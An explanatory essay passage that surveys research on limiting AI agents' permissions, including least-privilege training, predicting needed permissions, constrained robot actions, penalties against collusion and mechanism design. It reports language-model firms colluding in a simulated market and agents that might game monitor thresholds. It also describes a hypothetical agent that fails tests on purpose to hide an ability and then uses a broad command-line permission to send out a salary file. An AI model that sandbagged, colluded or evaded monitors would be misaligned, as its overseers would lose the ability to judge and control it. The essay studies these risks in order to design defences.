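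Strict permissions can also have little effect on success rates in difficult work. In *Permission Denied* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 82.5% of a set of coding tasks with ordinary permissions and 79.3% under a strict policy based on a US government security standard. The difference is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, although the cost of the runs rose by 24%. But the comparison covers only the 82 tasks known to be solvable under the strict policy, so it would not count any tasks the policy made impossible.

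Designers can instead train an agent to use no more authority than it needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a trained agent behaved safely in all 1,020 episodes on types of task it had not been trained on, compared with 689 before training. That agent came from the most stable of three training runs. On a routine set of tasks, it succeeded safely 97.6% of the time, compared with about 86% for the agents from the other two runs. The agent still had the permissions it didn't need, so the training produced only a stated constraint.

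### Who decides what a task needs?

Noyan measured how well software can predict which permissions a task needs from the task's description. The test had 15 permissions, each with a risk score of 1 to 3, and each task was labelled with the minimum set it needed. One predictor was a small model trained on 500 labelled tasks, and the other was Claude Haiku 4.5 with six examples in its prompt. Each gave a confidence for every permission, and Noyan varied the confidence required to grant it.

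| Predictor and setting | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Average risk score of unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
| Small model, standard | 21% | 0.63 |
| Small model, loosest | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, standard | 11% | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 2.88 |

At looser settings, each predictor denied fewer needed permissions but granted more unneeded ones. At the standard setting, the small model granted at least one unneeded permission in 23% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 42%. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must fail fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met that standard at any setting. The figures are rough because they come from 100 test tasks, and the small model's 21% is compatible with a true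 rate from about 14% to 30%.

Noyan's main result is more favourable. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted total, and adding the small model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%. But the measure counts every permission removed, including the ones tasks needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%.

Language models also make mistakes when they turn a written policy into rules that a computer can enforce. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes how "the assigned nurse" can become any nurse, which opens a patient's record to the whole ward. When a model wrote the rules directly, it left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that depended on ownership, and the status condition in 44% of those that depended on a status. These rules still compile and run. *ToolGuardian*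 (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and a checker will enforce a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one.

All these tests compare permissions with a label or a written policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, instead asked 205 people what they would let a future personal assistant share, and with which apps. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier choices and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were counted.

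Its other published scores allow an estimate of both kinds of error, if a "positive" prediction means permission to share. In 1,000 requests, the system would refuse about 103 that the user would have allowed, and allow about 46 that the user would have refused. Those 46 are about 15% of all the requests the user would have refused. That error rate may be tolerable for restaurant preferences, but few people would accept it for medical records.

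A single default for everybody would not solve this. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that few requests got the same verdict from all participants, and that one person might share their location with one app but not another. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the regularities that make prediction possible, since people were fairly consistent within a given context. They also found that participants often granted too much or too little by their own standards, so a system that learns from these choices may copy the mistakes.

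*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) recommends that language models draft permissions and point out ambiguities before work starts, while people make the final decision. That seems sensible for an agent that runs a few long tasks a day. With hundreds of short tasks, people tire of approving requests and may stop reading them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken approval can give an agent more access than it needs.

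### Obeying the limit but losing the task

A permission check can refuse an action, and the agent then tries something else. A robot arm that is already moving usually needs a replacement action, and the choice of replacement can spoil the task. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) studies robots that learned from demonstrations and then met obstacles that were not in those demonstrations.

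Projection, the obvious correction, moves the robot's planned action to the nearest one that avoids the obstacle. But that action may be one the robot would almost never have planned, such as a sideways jerk that misses the object it was reaching for. Rejection instead discards the unsafe plan and draws new ones until one is safe. The result is always something the robot might naturally have done, but the search takes too long when safe plans are rare.

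CS-Pi combines the two. The robot's model produces actions by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. CS-Pi projects a planned action to the nearest safe point, partly covers the result with noise, and lets the unchanged model remove the noise again. It repeats this until the model itself produces a safe action, or until it reaches a limit on attempts. The projected action's share of the mixture is

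n = k/(k + δ)

where δ is how far the projection moved the action and k is a constant. With k = 1, a plan that moved by 0.25 keeps 80% of the projected action and gets 20% noise, so the model makes a small adjustment. A plan that moved by 3 keeps only 25%, which leaves the model free to choose a different route, perhaps passing the obstacle on the other side.

In the simplest test, a simulated agent crossed a flat area to a goal, with six arrangements of new obstacles and 200 runs for each. The table gives the results for five of the eight methods.

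| Method | Reached the goal without a collision | Stayed entirely within the demonstrated area |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.2% | 80.0% |
| Rejection | 79.4% | 75.0% |
| Projection | 99.8% | 64.0% |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| CS-Pi | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Projection almost always avoided collisions, but more than a third of its runs left the area the demonstrations covered. Its actions were also, on average, extremely improbable under the robot's original model, though a few very strange runs could account for much of that average. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that corrects the plan at every step of noise removal, came close to CS-Pi here.

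The loss is clearer in a simulation where a robot arm had to move a cube from a shelf to a table. Projection hit an obstacle in 6.0% of 150 tasks but safely completed only 55.3%, because it often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacle. CS-Pi safely completed 81.3% and SafeDiffuser 13.3%. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and projection in 8, but there were too few trials to tell which method is better.

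Staying close to the demonstrations is itself a proxy for what the designers want. The agent with no constraint stayed close to them in 80% of runs but nearly always hit something. The best way round an obstacle may sometimes be a movement nobody demonstrated. CS-Pi also plans only a short sequence of movements at a time. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that it can't recover from a safe sequence that has no safe continuation, so a robot using it can still leave the viable region.

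### Changing the incentives as well

Designers can remove options, and they can also make bad ones unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, January 2026) proposes doing both for groups of AI agents. A public rulebook gives each agent a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, which determines the actions available to it. The agent's recorded behaviour changes its standing. An agent that breaks a rule is penalised and may lose some of its options, which it can regain by behaving well.

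The penalty has to outweigh the gain. If breaking a rule earns an agent Δ and the system catches it with probability p, an expected penalty S deters it when

pS ≥ Δ

For example, if two sellers each earn an extra $1,000 by colluding and the system detects one case in four, the penalty must be at least $4,000.

The companion paper *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a simulated market. Language models ran two competing firms that sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. Such firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three arrangements.

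| Arrangement | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

Collusion fell in all six combinations of models, while the written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded slightly more under it. The test provides little evidence about removing options, because the system issued only 12 suspensions, compared with 427 fines and 303 warnings. It turned down 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. The firms also received a new notice about their standing each round, so the notices, as well as the fines, may have reduced collusion.

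The monitor checked for firms that specialised in one product and for products dominated by one firm, and the researchers used the same two features to score collusion. Two firms could therefore each make a little less of every product and raise prices without scoring very high for collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Fines also work only if they reduce something the agent values. These models had instructions to maximise profit, but it isn't obvious what would deter a coding agent whose only goal is to pass its tests.

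### When the designers don't know what is possible

Permissions and penalties both assume that the designers know roughly what an agent can do. Mechanism design is the study, in economics, of how to set rules for people with private information. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends it to agents whose abilities are private too. In the paper's model, the designer knows every action that some agent might take, but not which of them this particular agent can carry out.

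Passing a test proves that an agent has the ability being tested, since a weaker agent couldn't pass. Failing doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because a capable agent can fail on purpose to appear weaker.

Suppose designers give the office agent a command line so that it can rename files. The agent fails to write a working program in tests, so they see no need to restrict programs. If it failed on purpose, the single entry "command line" on their allow-list lets it do nearly everything the computer can do, including sending the salary file without using the email tool. The designers of the July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation likewise believed that their agents could not reach the internet.

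Bergemann and colleagues show that the value of testing depends on which agents have an incentive to hide their abilities. In their simplified setting, if more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, she can set permissions as well as if she knew each agent's abilities and aims. If more capable agents have aims further from hers, testing doesn't help her, and her best option is to give every agent the same set of permitted actions.
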